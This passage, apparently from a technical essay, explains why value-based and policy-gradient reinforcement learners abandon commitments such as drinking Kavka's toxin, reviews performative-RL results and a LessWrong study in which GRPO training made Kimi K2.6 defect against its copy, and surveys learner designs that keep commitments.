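If the agent instead stops exploring, or never starts, its estimates need to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. Bell and colleagues showed that its limiting policy then need only be weakly ratifiable. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, because it takes only one action in each state and there is no second action to compare it with. Always drinking and always taking one box in Newcomb's problem are therefore both weakly ratifiable.

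An agent can therefore keep the commitment indefinitely if its initial estimate of the value of refusing is low enough. Suppose its initial estimates are 0 for drinking and −5 for refusing, and it always takes the action with the higher estimate. It drinks on the first day, and the payer has already paid because it read a $d$ of 1. The estimate for drinking falls towards −1 over time but stays above −5. The agent never refuses, so it never learns that the value of refusing is 0, and it keeps earning 9 a day.

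With a little exploration, the agent eventually learns to refuse. Suppose it refuses one time in a hundred, and each refusal moves its estimate of the value of refusing a tenth of the way towards 0. The sixteenth refusal, after about 1,600 days, raises the estimate from −1.03 to −0.93, which is above the −1 for drinking. Until then the agent earns about 8.92 a day, and afterwards about 0.1. If it averaged the rewards it had observed and ignored its initial guess, a single refusal would be enough.

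The agent profits by luck. Its estimate of −5 for not drinking in the afternoon is false, and the morning's payment played no part in forming it. If the payer offered 0.1 instead of 10, the same agent would still drink every day and lose 0.9 each time. If it had attached the −5 to drinking instead, it would have refused from the start, never been paid, and earned 0 every day. By its own estimates the agent is not making a sacrifice, since it drinks to avoid an outcome it takes to be worse.

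This exception also applies only to commitments that don't involve chance. In the version of the toxin process where drinking costs 8, the best policy drinks 62.5 per cent of the time. That policy takes two actions with different values, −8 and 0, so it is not even weakly ratifiable, and a value-based agent cannot converge to it with or without exploration. Bell and colleagues give a similar example, in which one action always pays 1 more than the other but both pay less as the policy moves away from an even mixture. The best policy takes the better action 50.5 per cent of the time, but the learner always moves away from that policy because of the difference of 1.

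### Learners that never settle

The theorem identifies where a policy can converge, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take one box most of the time without ever settling on doing so. Consider an ε-greedy agent that explores one time in ten and estimates each action's value as the average of all the rewards it has brought. While the agent favours one box, taking one box brings 9 on average and taking both brings 14. Its occasional exploratory choices of both boxes therefore raise the estimate for taking both until the agent switches. Once it favours both boxes, taking both brings only 6 on average, and because the agent now does so nine times in ten, the estimate soon drops and the agent switches back.

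The two estimates balance when the agent favours one box in about 83 per cent of rounds. It then earns about 8.8 per round, whereas an agent that always favours both boxes earns 5.5. With less exploration, the agent favours one box even more often. Early luck matters, because an agent that has favoured both boxes in more than about 83 per cent of past rounds will have too low an average for one box and will keep favouring both.

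Such a cycle cannot arise in the toxin process, because the payment comes before the act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's response affects the reward that follows the act, so the agent's estimate of the value of taking both boxes depends on which policy it was following when it took both.

Some learners fail to settle even when the best policy is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a traveller must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has read the traveller's policy and waits in one of the two cities, choosing each with the same probability as the policy does. The traveller gets 0 for meeting Death and 10 for avoiding him. The best policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which earns 5 on average and is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. An ε-greedy agent can never adopt it, since it always favours one city. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it earns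 about 0.2 a day, even if it divides its time equally between the cities over a year, because Death responds to each day's policy and not to the yearly average.

A softmax agent can split its choices evenly, and Bell and colleagues tested whether it would learn a suitable mixture. They changed the problem so that meeting Death in Aleppo gave a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy, again the only strongly ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is easy to distinguish from the even split that any softmax agent shows at a high temperature. They set the temperature on round $n$ to $n^{-\alpha}$, so a larger $\alpha$ meant faster cooling.

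They tested a range of values of $\alpha$, running the agent 20,000 times for each, or 510,000 times for each value between 0.5 and 0.55, where the results had a puzzling kink. They counted a run as a success if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. That estimate should be about 6.7 under the best mixture and 5 for an agent that always goes to Aleppo. The agent converged reliably when its temperature fell slowly enough. When the temperature falls too fast, small errors in the estimates can make the agent favour one city almost completely, which leaves it in much the same position as an ε-greedy agent.

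Slow cooling is not always enough to make the agent's policy converge. Bell and colleagues built a three-action *Repellor Problem* whose only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose evenly among the actions. Each action's expected reward is the probability of the next action in a fixed circular order, plus a bonus that applies only while the policy gives every action at least a quarter of the probability. Near an even mixture, the bonus is about five times the action's own probability. An action the agent takes slightly more often therefore has a slightly higher expected reward, so the agent takes it even more often and moves away from the mixture. They proved that a softmax agent cooling to zero almost surely never converges, provided that in the limit tiny differences between its estimates make much larger differences to its policy. The even mixture has an expected reward of about 2 per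 round, while any policy that gives some action less than a quarter of the probability has an expected reward of less than 1/3.

Their other example bears more directly on commitment. In *loss-averse rock-paper-scissors*, the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An agent that always played rock would draw every game and earn 0, the highest average any policy can achieve. But always playing rock is not strongly ratifiable, because paper would win 1 against an opponent who always plays rock. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability, which earns −3 on average, the lowest of any policy.

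Bell and colleagues ran a softmax agent with a temperature of $1/\log t$ and an ε-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on this game, five times each. The softmax agent showed no sign of converging. The ε-greedy agent kept switching its favourite action, staying with each one longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues conjectured that neither agent can settle in this game, but could not prove it. Lloyd Shapley described similar cycles in 1964, when he showed that players who keep responding to each other's past behaviour may never reach an equilibrium.

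The ε-greedy agent abandons every commitment it makes, but this is nearly harmless because each new commitment is as good as the last. Its opponent favours whichever move the agent currently favours, so the agent mostly draws and loses only about 0.09 per round to exploration. In the toxin process, only one commitment is worth having, so an agent that drops it has no good replacement.

### What the theorems leave out

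Bell and colleagues expected most real environments to be only partly policy-dependent. A self-driving car's surroundings, for example, respond mainly to what the car does. They studied value-based agents partly because engineers already have good versions of them. They left two other kinds of agent for later work: those whose policy is trained directly, and *model-based* agents, which learn to predict the results of actions and plan with those predictions.

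A model-based agent is unlikely to do better in the toxin process if its predictions depend only on the state and the action, because its best plan for the afternoon would still be to refuse the toxin. Better foresight would help only if the agent could also predict how the payer responds to its policy.

Separate research on *performative reinforcement learning* has produced results that bear on such planners. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if no other policy earns more once the environment has responded. Performative stability corresponds closely to strong ratifiability, and performative optimality to having the highest value in advance.

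They illustrate the difference with two actions, $a$ and $b$, and a policy that takes $a$ with probability $\theta$. The reward is $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$ for $b$, where $\epsilon$ is small. Since $b$ is never worse, always taking $b$ is stable, and it gives a reward of one half per step. But taking $a$ a quarter of the time increases the reward for $b$ enough to raise the average reward by $\epsilon/8$ per step. They require $\epsilon$ to be below a quarter, so this gain is less than 0.04, whereas the gap between the stable policy and the best one in the toxin process is 9.

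Mandal and colleagues studied repeated retraining, in which an engineer deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, solves the changed environment as if it were fixed, and deploys the solution. They proved that this converges to an approximately stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough to policy changes and the objective includes a penalty that prevents abrupt shifts. The toxin process responds strongly, so their guarantee may not apply. An engineer who deployed a policy that always drinks would observe a payer that always pays. If the payer's behavior were fixed, the best policy would be to take the money and refuse to drink, but the payer would stop paying as soon as the engineer deployed that policy.

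*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the requirement that the environment respond gently by letting the learner mix policies. The learner draws one policy at random at the start of each episode, and the environment then responds to that policy. The learning rule, Hedge, repeatedly shifts probability in each state towards actions with higher values, and shifts it faster in states the agent visits more often. Mandal proved that the resulting mixture of policies approaches *local stability* however abruptly the environment responds. In a locally stable mixture, the agent cannot gain by changing its actions in the states it visits, if the gains in each state are weighted by how often the agent currently visits it.

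*Global stability* also accounts for how a new policy would change which states the agent visits, and some environments have no globally stable mixture. Mandal constructed one in which the agent must survive a chain of steps, each with one safe action and one slightly risky one. Which action is safe depends on the agent's policy, and the arrangement is always the one that is worse for that policy. Some mixtures are locally stable there, but under every mixture the agent could gain by switching to another policy for the whole chain.

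Mixing policies doesn't help an agent keep its commitment in the toxin process. Whenever a mixture includes a policy that sometimes drinks, the agent could gain by refusing to drink on the afternoons when it has been paid under that policy. The only stable mixture, locally or globally, is to always refuse.

By 2025 some researchers in this field had begun to see stability as the wrong goal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for pursuing a stable policy that may be suboptimal, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) adapted policy-gradient training with the same goal in *Performative Policy Gradient*. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, cite the ratifiability theorem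 as a reason to build agents that evaluate whole policies. These proposals are all consistent with the theorem, because in each of them the agent no longer chooses each action by its own estimated value.

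## Does training the policy directly do any better?

Value-based agents stop drinking the toxin because they rank actions by what can still follow from them. A policy-gradient agent instead adjusts its parameters to raise the expected total reward. In the toxin process, that total is the value in advance, $J$, which includes the payment and is highest when the agent always drinks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that policy-gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation entirely. This looks like an advantage because the best policy in the toxin process violates Bellman's optimality equation, so one might expect the agent to reach $d = 1$ and earn 9 a day.

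An agent that followed the true slope of $J$ would do that. But the standard methods follow an estimate that leaves out how the payer responds to the policy, and in the toxin process that estimate has the wrong sign.

### The missing term

A learner can't calculate the slope of $J$ directly, because it doesn't know the rules of its environment. It has to estimate the slope from sample episodes. The classic estimator, REINFORCE, goes back to work by Ronald Williams in 1992. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives it in this form:

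$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)\right].$$

The first bracket is the direction that would make the agent's actions in the episode more probable, and the second is the episode's total reward. On average, actions from episodes with high rewards become more probable and other actions become less probable.

The first bracket contains only the agent's own action probabilities, although the probability of a whole episode also depends on how the environment moves from one state to the next. The logarithm turns the product of these probabilities into a sum, and the environment's terms have a slope of zero if they don't depend on the policy's parameters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the "magic" of the policy-gradient theorem, because the agent can improve using samples from the environment without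 knowing how it works.

The condition is easy to overlook because ordinary problems always meet it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states explicitly that only the policy depends on the parameters and that everything else counts as constant. The proof in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the condition when it treats rewards and transitions, for a given action, as independent of the policy. In the toxin process they depend on the policy, because the chance of payment is $d$.

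A day in the toxin process can go three ways.

| Course of the day | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | $1-d$ | 0 |
| Payment, then drinking | $d \times d$ | 9 |
| Payment, then refusing | $d \times (1-d)$ | 10 |

In the last two rows, the first factor is the payer's and the second is the agent's own. The true slope of $J$ takes both into account, but REINFORCE varies only the second:

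$$\underbrace{d \times 9 - d \times 10}_{\text{agent's own choice}} = -d, \qquad \underbrace{9d + 10(1-d)}_{\text{payer's response}} = 10 - d.$$

The two parts add up to the true slope, $10 - 2d$. The missing part, $10 - d$, is the agent's gain from being paid more often, and its magnitude is at least nine times that of the remaining part, $-d$.

| $d$ | Earnings per day | True slope | Expected estimate |
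|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 9 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.19 | 8.2 | −0.9 |

More samples don't help, because the estimate converges on $-d$. REINFORCE multiplies by the total reward, which includes the payment, but the agent collects 10 whether it then drinks or refuses, so the payment cancels out of the comparison.

Most practical versions of REINFORCE ignore rewards that came before the action. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* justifies this by saying that a later policy cannot affect an earlier reward. That is false in the toxin process, where the afternoon's policy determines the morning's payment. But ignoring the payment makes no difference there, because it had already cancelled out of the expected slope. Without the payment, drinking counts as −1 and refusing as 0, and the expected slope is still $-d$.

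When the payer forecasts single acts and makes an unseen payment beforehand, the agent, as with Q-learning, learns to drink only if the payment counts towards the act. Whether it drinks therefore depends on a routine technique for reducing noise.

Two newer methods have the same gap. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch of episodes for several updates and limits how far they can move the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training language models, runs the policy several times on the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average. Because the runs in a group share a policy, they all face the same $d$. The comparison shows that paid runs which drank earned 1 less than paid runs which refused, but not what a group with a higher $d$ would have earned.

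### How slowly the agent stops drinking

The estimated slope is negative for every $d$ above zero, so the agent drifts towards refusing. The theorem of Bell and colleagues doesn't cover policy-gradient agents, but here they reach the same result as value-based agents. Mandal and colleagues extended their result on repeated retraining in a similar way. Under their assumptions, an engineer who takes one gradient step after each deployment, instead of fully solving the changed environment, still arrives at a stable policy.

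The policy-gradient agent takes much longer to get there, though. Suppose it has a single parameter $\theta$ and drinks with probability

$$d = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the learner counts only rewards that follow the act, each drink lowers $\theta$ by $\alpha(1-d)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and each refusal leaves it unchanged. The agent drinks on a fraction $d^2$ of days, because it must first be paid. On average, then, $\theta$ falls by $\alpha d^2(1-d)$ a day. A small change in $\theta$ changes $d$ by $d(1-d)$ times as much, so the average daily fall in $d$ is

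$$\alpha\, d^3 (1-d)^2.$$

When $d$ is small, this is close to $\alpha d^3$. For small steps, the solution is $d \approx 1/\sqrt{2t}$, where $t$ is the number of days multiplied by $\alpha$. To halve its drinking, the agent must train for about four times as long.

With a step size of 0.1, an agent that starts at $d = 0.5$ takes about 715 days to fall to 0.1 and about 52,000 days to fall to 0.01. If its updates followed the true slope instead, it would climb from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 16 days. The decline is slow because, as $d$ falls, the agent is paid less often and drinks less often when paid, so it has fewer occasions to learn.

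Unlearning is also slow when $d$ starts high, but for a different reason. An agent that starts at $d = 0.99$ takes about 1,150 days to fall to one half, because it almost never refuses and a drink hardly moves $\theta$ when $d$ is near 1. It earns well in the meantime, whereas a Q-learner with equal starting estimates prefers refusing after its first drink. An engineer who stopped training early could think the policy-trained agent had learned to keep its commitment, when it had that disposition from the start and was slowly losing it.

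### A language model against its copy

Unlike an agent with one parameter, a large language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, and its training data includes many arguments about problems like Newcomb's. In August 2026, a research note on the forum LessWrong, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, reported the results of training such a model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, in a game against a copy of itself.

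The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The two copies have the same weights and read the same prompt, but they answer separately. The model's rewards in the basic version are as follows.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| Model defects | +2 | 0 |

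Cooperating means giving up one point so that the copy gets two. The two decision theories from Newcomb's problem lead to different choices here, at least on the note's usual account. A causal reasoner sees that its choice doesn't influence the copy's, so it defects. An evidential reasoner cooperates because it takes its own cooperation as evidence that copies like it usually cooperate.

What evidential reasoning recommends depends on how much evidence the model's choice gives about its copy's choice. If the model gives credence only to always cooperating and always defecting, its choice shows what the copy will do, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0. If it puts all its credence on one exact probability of cooperating, its choice gives no new evidence, and defecting is better by one point. A footnote covers an intermediate case, in which the model gives equal credence to every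 probability from 0 to 1. It should then expect the copy to cooperate with probability 2/3 if it cooperates itself and 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3, so even an evidential reasoner defects.

The usual gradient estimator omits the same kind of term here as in the toxin process. If the model cooperates with probability $p$, so does its copy, and the model's expected payoff is $p$. The true slope is therefore +1. The estimator holds the copy's behavior fixed, and cooperating then always lowers the model's payoff by one point, so the estimator's expected slope is −1. The missing term is +2, because the model gains two points when its copy cooperates.

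### The training and one group of answers

The authors wrote 32 prompts. In one, two vendors at a fair each either keep the standard price or cut it. In another, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but the model still reliably recognised the game. Four prompts, including one about rival runners, explicitly state that the model's choice has no direct effect on its copy's choice. That wording may have encouraged causal reasoning, which the training then reinforced.

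Half the prompts give a lone defector 10 points instead of 2, which changes the best policy. If both copies cooperate with probability $p$, each then earns $9p - 8p^2$ points on average. This is highest at $p = 9/16$, where each earns about 2.5 points, compared with 1 for always cooperating. Always defecting earns 0 in both versions, the lowest score of any shared policy.

At each training step, the model gave 16 answers to each prompt, 512 in all. Each answer's grade was the average payoff it would have received against the other 15 answers in its group. A variant of GRPO then reinforced each answer according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average. Training ran for 70 steps, until the model's behaviour settled, and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

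Take a group of 16 answers to one of the basic prompts, with 8 cooperators and 8 defectors.

1. Each cooperator faces 7 other cooperators, for +1 each, and 8 defectors, for −1 each. Its grade is $(7-8)/15 = -1/15$.
2. Each defector faces 8 cooperators, for +2 each, and 7 other defectors, for 0 each. Its grade is $16/15$.
3. The group's average is 0.5, so defectors stand about 0.57 above it and cooperators about 0.57 below.
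4. The update makes defecting more likely and cooperating less likely.

If all 16 had cooperated, each would have received a grade of 1, twice this group's average. But the group would have produced no update, because no answer would have been above or below the average. The same happens when all 16 defect and receive 0. Training compares answers only within a group, so it never compares universal cooperation with universal defection. In a mixed group, each defector's grade is 17/15 of a point higher than each cooperator's, however many cooperators there are.

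The note shows the model's reasoning on the fair prompt at three stages. At the first step, the model wavers at length before deciding to hold its price, reasoning that an identical vendor will make the same choice. Halfway through training, it reaches the same decision for the same reason. By the last step, it slashes its price, concluding that slashing is better whatever the other vendor does. It still mentions that the other vendor is a copy, but only as a reason to expect both to slash.

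### Does the training method cause the defection?

In the note's example, the raw payoffs already favour defection. A model that cooperates nine times in ten earns 0.8 on average when it cooperates and 1.8 when it defects. Some readers of the note blamed the grading instead, and one objected that a model rewarded for doing better than its peers will naturally turn against them. But subtracting the group's average mainly reduces noise and isn't what favours defection.

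Another reader pointed out that the model's average reward had fallen during training, and argued that a method that lowers the reward it is supposed to raise is catastrophically broken. Others replied that standard methods are supposed to improve a policy against fixed partners, and that this one had done so. With any fixed partner, the trained model would get a higher reward than the original. Its reward fell during training because its partner was changing too.

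Both sides describe the same gap. The objection is fair from the engineer's point of view, since the engineer wanted a high total from the pair and got a low one. But the estimator worked as its designers intended, with no programming error, in a problem that violates the assumption behind it.

A third dispute was about PPO, which one commenter thought would produce evidential reasoning. Others disagreed, since PPO differs from REINFORCE mainly in how it reuses data and limits updates. The commenter cited Oesterheld (2019), who studied agents scored after each action by an overseer, who may base the score on beliefs about the world. In Newcomb's problem, an overseer who hasn't looked inside the opaque box could reasonably expect an agent that takes one box to be rich, and so score that action highly. Training on those scores would then favour taking one box. The commenter agreed that PPO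 favours causal behaviour when the reward comes straight from the payoffs, as it did for Kimi. Overseer scoring would help little in the toxin process, because an overseer who could see the bank balance would still score refusing higher.

### From choices to opinions

Theory predicted the defection, and the authors were more interested in whether it would spread to the model's general views. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues had asked whether training in Newcomb-like settings would incline a language model towards causal decision theory even on abstract questions. The result for Kimi suggests that such training can have this effect.

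The trained model named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as the original model did when asked for its favourite decision theory, across 1,000 samples. Before training, the other theories it named were mostly functional and updateless decision theory, which roughly tell an agent to follow whichever decision rule would serve it best overall. The model seldom named evidential decision theory itself.

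The model also answered 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a benchmark on decision theory. On 24 of them its answer switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and on 2 it switched the other way. Only 3 of the 24 involved prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, 7 involved predictors, 8 involved several parties, 3 involved a stag hunt (a game in which cooperation pays only if the other player joins in), and 3 were abstract. This spread across problems makes it unlikely that the model had merely memorised the answer to one game.

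These counts use one sampled answer per question, so some of the changes are noise. But noise alone would have moved answers in both directions about equally often, so it is hard to explain by chance why 24 moved one way and only 2 the other. Repeated sampling on one question showed a smaller shift, with the share of answers favouring causal decision theory rising from 11.8 to 25.4 per cent. That question mentioned a survey in which LessWrong users strongly favoured taking one box, and asked which theory the model agreed with more.

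The wording of a question could also hide the effect. When the authors asked whether cooperating with a copy was irrational, the original model never answered yes in 20 tries, while the trained model did so in 18. When they asked whether LessWrong recommended irrational behaviour in this game, neither model ever answered yes. In its reasoning, the trained model tended to arrive at LessWrong's view that cooperation is rational. A commenter made the related criticism that a model's stated favourite may reflect what it predicts the person asking wants to hear. The experiment shows that training changed the model's answers about decision theory, but it doesn't establish that training changed a stable preference.

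The authors acknowledged that they had kept the environment very simple and chosen a design that made the effect easy to produce. They thought developers were very unlikely to train commercial models on games that mirror this one so directly. They expected the pressure in ordinary multi-agent training to be weaker and noisier, but had no good estimate of its size. They also thought deliberate training towards other views might easily override it. They reported broadly similar results from an earlier run, but had changed its prompts partway through, so the main figures rest on one run of one model.

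More capable models have so far moved in the opposite direction. In the same note, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their favourite in all 100 samples. One of the benchmark's developers commented that this probably means companies have not yet done much of the relevant kind of multi-agent training. The evidence also fits the possibility that other parts of training outweigh the effect.

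### Other models and other games

Models from several families have learned to defect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used a multi-agent form of GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against themselves in three two-player games, and all the models ended up playing greedily. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, their rewards started above the level that greedy play earns and gradually fell to it. In a bargaining game with messages, the trained agents honestly told each other how much they valued the coins, and then each claimed all of them.

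This is weaker evidence for the missing term than the Kimi result, because these games last several rounds. A partner that remembers a greedy move can retaliate, so cooperation can be locally rational, and an ordinary learner could in principle discover this. The models' failure may have been due as much to how rarely their partners retaliated as to the form of the gradient.

Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards. In the bargaining game, two such agents earned 49.9 each per round, compared with 27.5 each for two greedy agents. But when a cooperative agent met a greedy one, it earned 17.5 and the greedy agent earned 50.6. Because the summed reward includes the partner's gain, using it in Kimi's game would make cooperating the better act whatever the copy did, so cooperating would no longer be locally irrational.

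### From the copy game to the toxin

Kimi's game is not a commitment problem, because the two copies choose at the same time, neither settles on a plan it could later abandon, and no benefit arrives before the costly act. The note compares the game to the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's policy. The toxin process adds an earlier payment that the agent can see when it acts.

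Applying the result to commitments is therefore an inference, based on a term that training leaves out in both problems. That term is the effect of the model's policy on its copy's behaviour in the copy game, and on the payer's behaviour in the toxin process. The mathematics supports the inference for what training favours at each step, but gives less support for a language model's opinions, which depend on how the model generalises from what it has learned.

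We also can't learn much about the toxin from the shift from evidential to causal answers alone, since both theories recommend refusing to drink it once the money has arrived. The model's declining support for functional and updateless theories is more relevant, since those can recommend keeping a commitment after the benefit has arrived. One commenter predicted that training on Parfit's hitchhiker would also increase a model's support for causal decision theory. Such an experiment would test the inference directly, because the hitchhiker has to pay after he is rescued.

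The note suggests that a model could withstand its own training by choosing the policy it would want all its copies to follow, and then following it. In the basic game, the model would always cooperate, so no group would contain a defecting answer for training to reinforce. But if a lone defector received 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate only 75 per cent of the time. Some answers would then defect, and the note predicts that training would reinforce them until the model always defected.

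Commitments in the toxin process are vulnerable in the same way. When drinking costs 1, the best policy always drinks, so the estimator has no refusals to compare with drinking. When drinking costs 8, the best policy refuses on 37.5 per cent of paid afternoons. Each refusal earns 8 more than drinking would have, so a policy-gradient agent that starts from the best policy learns to refuse more often.

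## Which changes to the learner make it keep the commitment?

Value-based and policy-gradient learners both learn to refuse the toxin because they compare drinking with refusing without counting the reward that a disposition to drink earns in the morning. An engineer can make the learner count that reward in several ways. The smallest change gives the agent one more action and keeps the learning algorithm the same.

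### An extra action at midnight

Suppose the toxin process starts the night before, when the agent can either bind itself to drink or stay free. If it binds itself, it cannot refuse the next afternoon, so the payer reads a drinking probability of 1 and pays, which makes binding worth 10 − 1 = 9. If it stays free, the day goes as before and is worth $J(d)$, where $d$ is now the probability that the unbound agent drinks once it has the money.

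An ordinary Q-learner learns to bind itself because the payment comes after the binding and so counts towards the action value of binding. If the estimates start at 0 and move a tenth of the way towards each observation, the first night of binding raises the estimated value of binding to 1, and later nights move it towards 9. Staying free is worth 4.75 to an agent that drinks half the time, but this value falls to 0 as the unbound agent learns to refuse the drink.

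This result is consistent with the ratifiability theorem of Bell and colleagues. Binding itself is locally rational at midnight, and an unbound agent still does better by refusing to drink in the afternoon. If the binding failed after the payment, the agent would refuse. It has learned to precommit, which Kavka's contract forbids, but not to keep a commitment when nothing forces it to.

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision rule is at fault if it does badly only when the agent cannot bind itself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) argued that it is not. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, showed that their claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggested rejecting it. If the claim were right, the 9 a day that a Q-learner misses in the original toxin process would not count against Q-learning, since letting the learner bind itself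 with one extra action recovers it, but an engineer who cannot provide that action would still lose the 9 a day.

### Values for whole policies

A larger change is to have the learner rate policies instead of actions. In the morning it picks either "drinker" or "refuser", follows that policy all day, and records the day's total reward. The drinker policy earns 9 and the refuser policy earns 0, so the learner prefers drinker after trying each once. According to Bell and colleagues, most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems used this kind of setup, and usually showed that the learner converges to the best of the policies it considers.

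*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) uses an evolutionary model to compare two types of player. Players are randomly matched with predictors, who can observe a player's type and infer what that player will choose. One type accounts for its own predictability when it calculates expected utilities and takes one box, while the other ignores its predictability and takes both. Evolution favours the first type because a type's success includes what predictors give it for being that type. For the same reason, people who drink the toxin would spread through a population that faced Kavka's billionaire.

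Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, showed that repeating whatever brought high rewards in similar past problems, a rule often called the law of effect, amounts to evidential decision theory. In the toxin process, refusing brings 1 more reward than drinking if the agent repeats acts in the afternoon, but drinking brings 9 more if it repeats policies for the whole day.

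A policy-valued learner can still refuse in the afternoon, and refusing would still raise its reward by 1. It keeps its commitment because it has no step at which it compares refusing with keeping it. A sceptic could, with some justification, call this an internal constraint.

The method also works only if the payer reads the policy the agent has picked for that day. If the payer instead reads the agent before it picks, and the agent is 90 per cent likely to pick drinker, the payer pays on 90 per cent of mornings whichever policy the agent then picks. Drinker earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 on average and refuser earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the learner shifts towards refuser. The same happens if the payer runs a copy of the agent and the copy picks independently.

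The main drawback is the number of policies. An agent with two actions in each of $n$ states has $2^n$ deterministic policies, which is 1,024 for ten states and more than a billion for thirty. A Q-learner with thirty states needs only 60 estimates.

Randomised policies make learning harder. When the penalty for drinking is 8, the best policy drinks 62.5 per cent of the time and earns 3.125 a day. If the learner chooses among policies spaced ten percentage points apart, it can do almost as well by drinking 60 per cent of the time, which earns 3.12. But drinking 70 per cent of the time earns 3.08, and the learner would have to try each of these two policies for about 18,000 days before the difference between them was as large as its standard error. Choosing 70 per cent by mistake would lose only 0.04 a day.

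### Predicting the value of untried policies

In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict a policy's expected total reward, $J$, from a description of the policy, so that they would not have to try every policy. The training data paired policies with the average reward each had earned. The network can then estimate $J$ for policies that nobody has run, and an engineer can adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the estimate.

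A policy is hard to describe because it may itself be a network with a great many weights. Harb and colleagues fed each policy the same small set of artificial states and used the probabilities it gave to its actions as its *fingerprint*. Training adjusted these states together with the evaluation network, so that the fingerprints became more informative.

The toxin process would need only one probing state, the afternoon with the money in the account. The policy's response to that state is $d$, which the payer also reads. The evaluation network would learn $J(d)$, and adjusting the policy to raise $J(d)$ would lead to $d = 1$.

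Harb and colleagues tested the method only on ordinary problems. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they generated 1,000 random policies, ran each for 100 episodes, and discarded every policy that averaged more than 30 out of 100. They then started from new random policies and followed the evaluation network's slope to improve them. Policies with a single layer reached about 70. Policies with more layers came close to the maximum when the evaluation network used fingerprints, but didn't improve when it received a plain list of their weights.

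In Swimmer, a simulated worm that has to move forward, they used 2,000 policies with 500 runs each. All five policies they improved this way beat the published scores of three standard algorithms.

Bell and colleagues said that this approach avoids the failures of value-based agents in principle, but left open how practical it is. The million runs behind the Swimmer result would take much longer in a policy-dependent environment, because each of the 2,000 policies would have to be in force long enough for the environment to respond to it. A car company, for example, would need to let other drivers get used to one driving style after another. The network's predictions can also be wrong for policies unlike the ones in its training data, so Harb and colleagues suggest limiting the number of adjustments and checking from time to time that real performance is still rising.

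One proposed extension, having the network predict a policy's value from any state rather than only from the start, would undo the benefit here. From the paid state, a policy that drinks with probability $d$ is worth $-d$, so an agent that chose its policy by that estimate in the afternoon would refuse to drink.

### Putting the missing term back

A policy-gradient learner needs only a better estimate of the gradient, because the usual one leaves out the payer's response. One way to get this is to change the parameters slightly in each direction, run whole days with each version, and compare the total rewards. *Evolution strategies* develop this idea by trying many random changes to the parameters and moving towards the ones that earned more.

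For an agent that drinks half the time, the true slope of daily earnings with respect to $d$ is 9, whereas REINFORCE gives −0.5. An agent that drinks 60 per cent of the time earns 5.64 a day and one that drinks 40 per cent of the time earns 3.84, a difference of 1.8 for a change of 0.2 in $d$.

The change must be in place before the payer reads the policy. If the engineer varied only what happened in the afternoon, after the payer had read $d = 0.5$, the payment would be the same in both versions and the comparison would again give −0.5.

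The comparison is also noisy. Because each day's reward is 0, 9 or 10, the engineer needs about 120 days of each version before the difference of 1.8 is three times its standard error. This is manageable with one parameter. Harb and colleagues point out that with a large network, testing each parameter separately would in theory give the exact slope but would take far too long. Evolution strategies change all the parameters together, which needs fewer runs but makes the estimate noisier.

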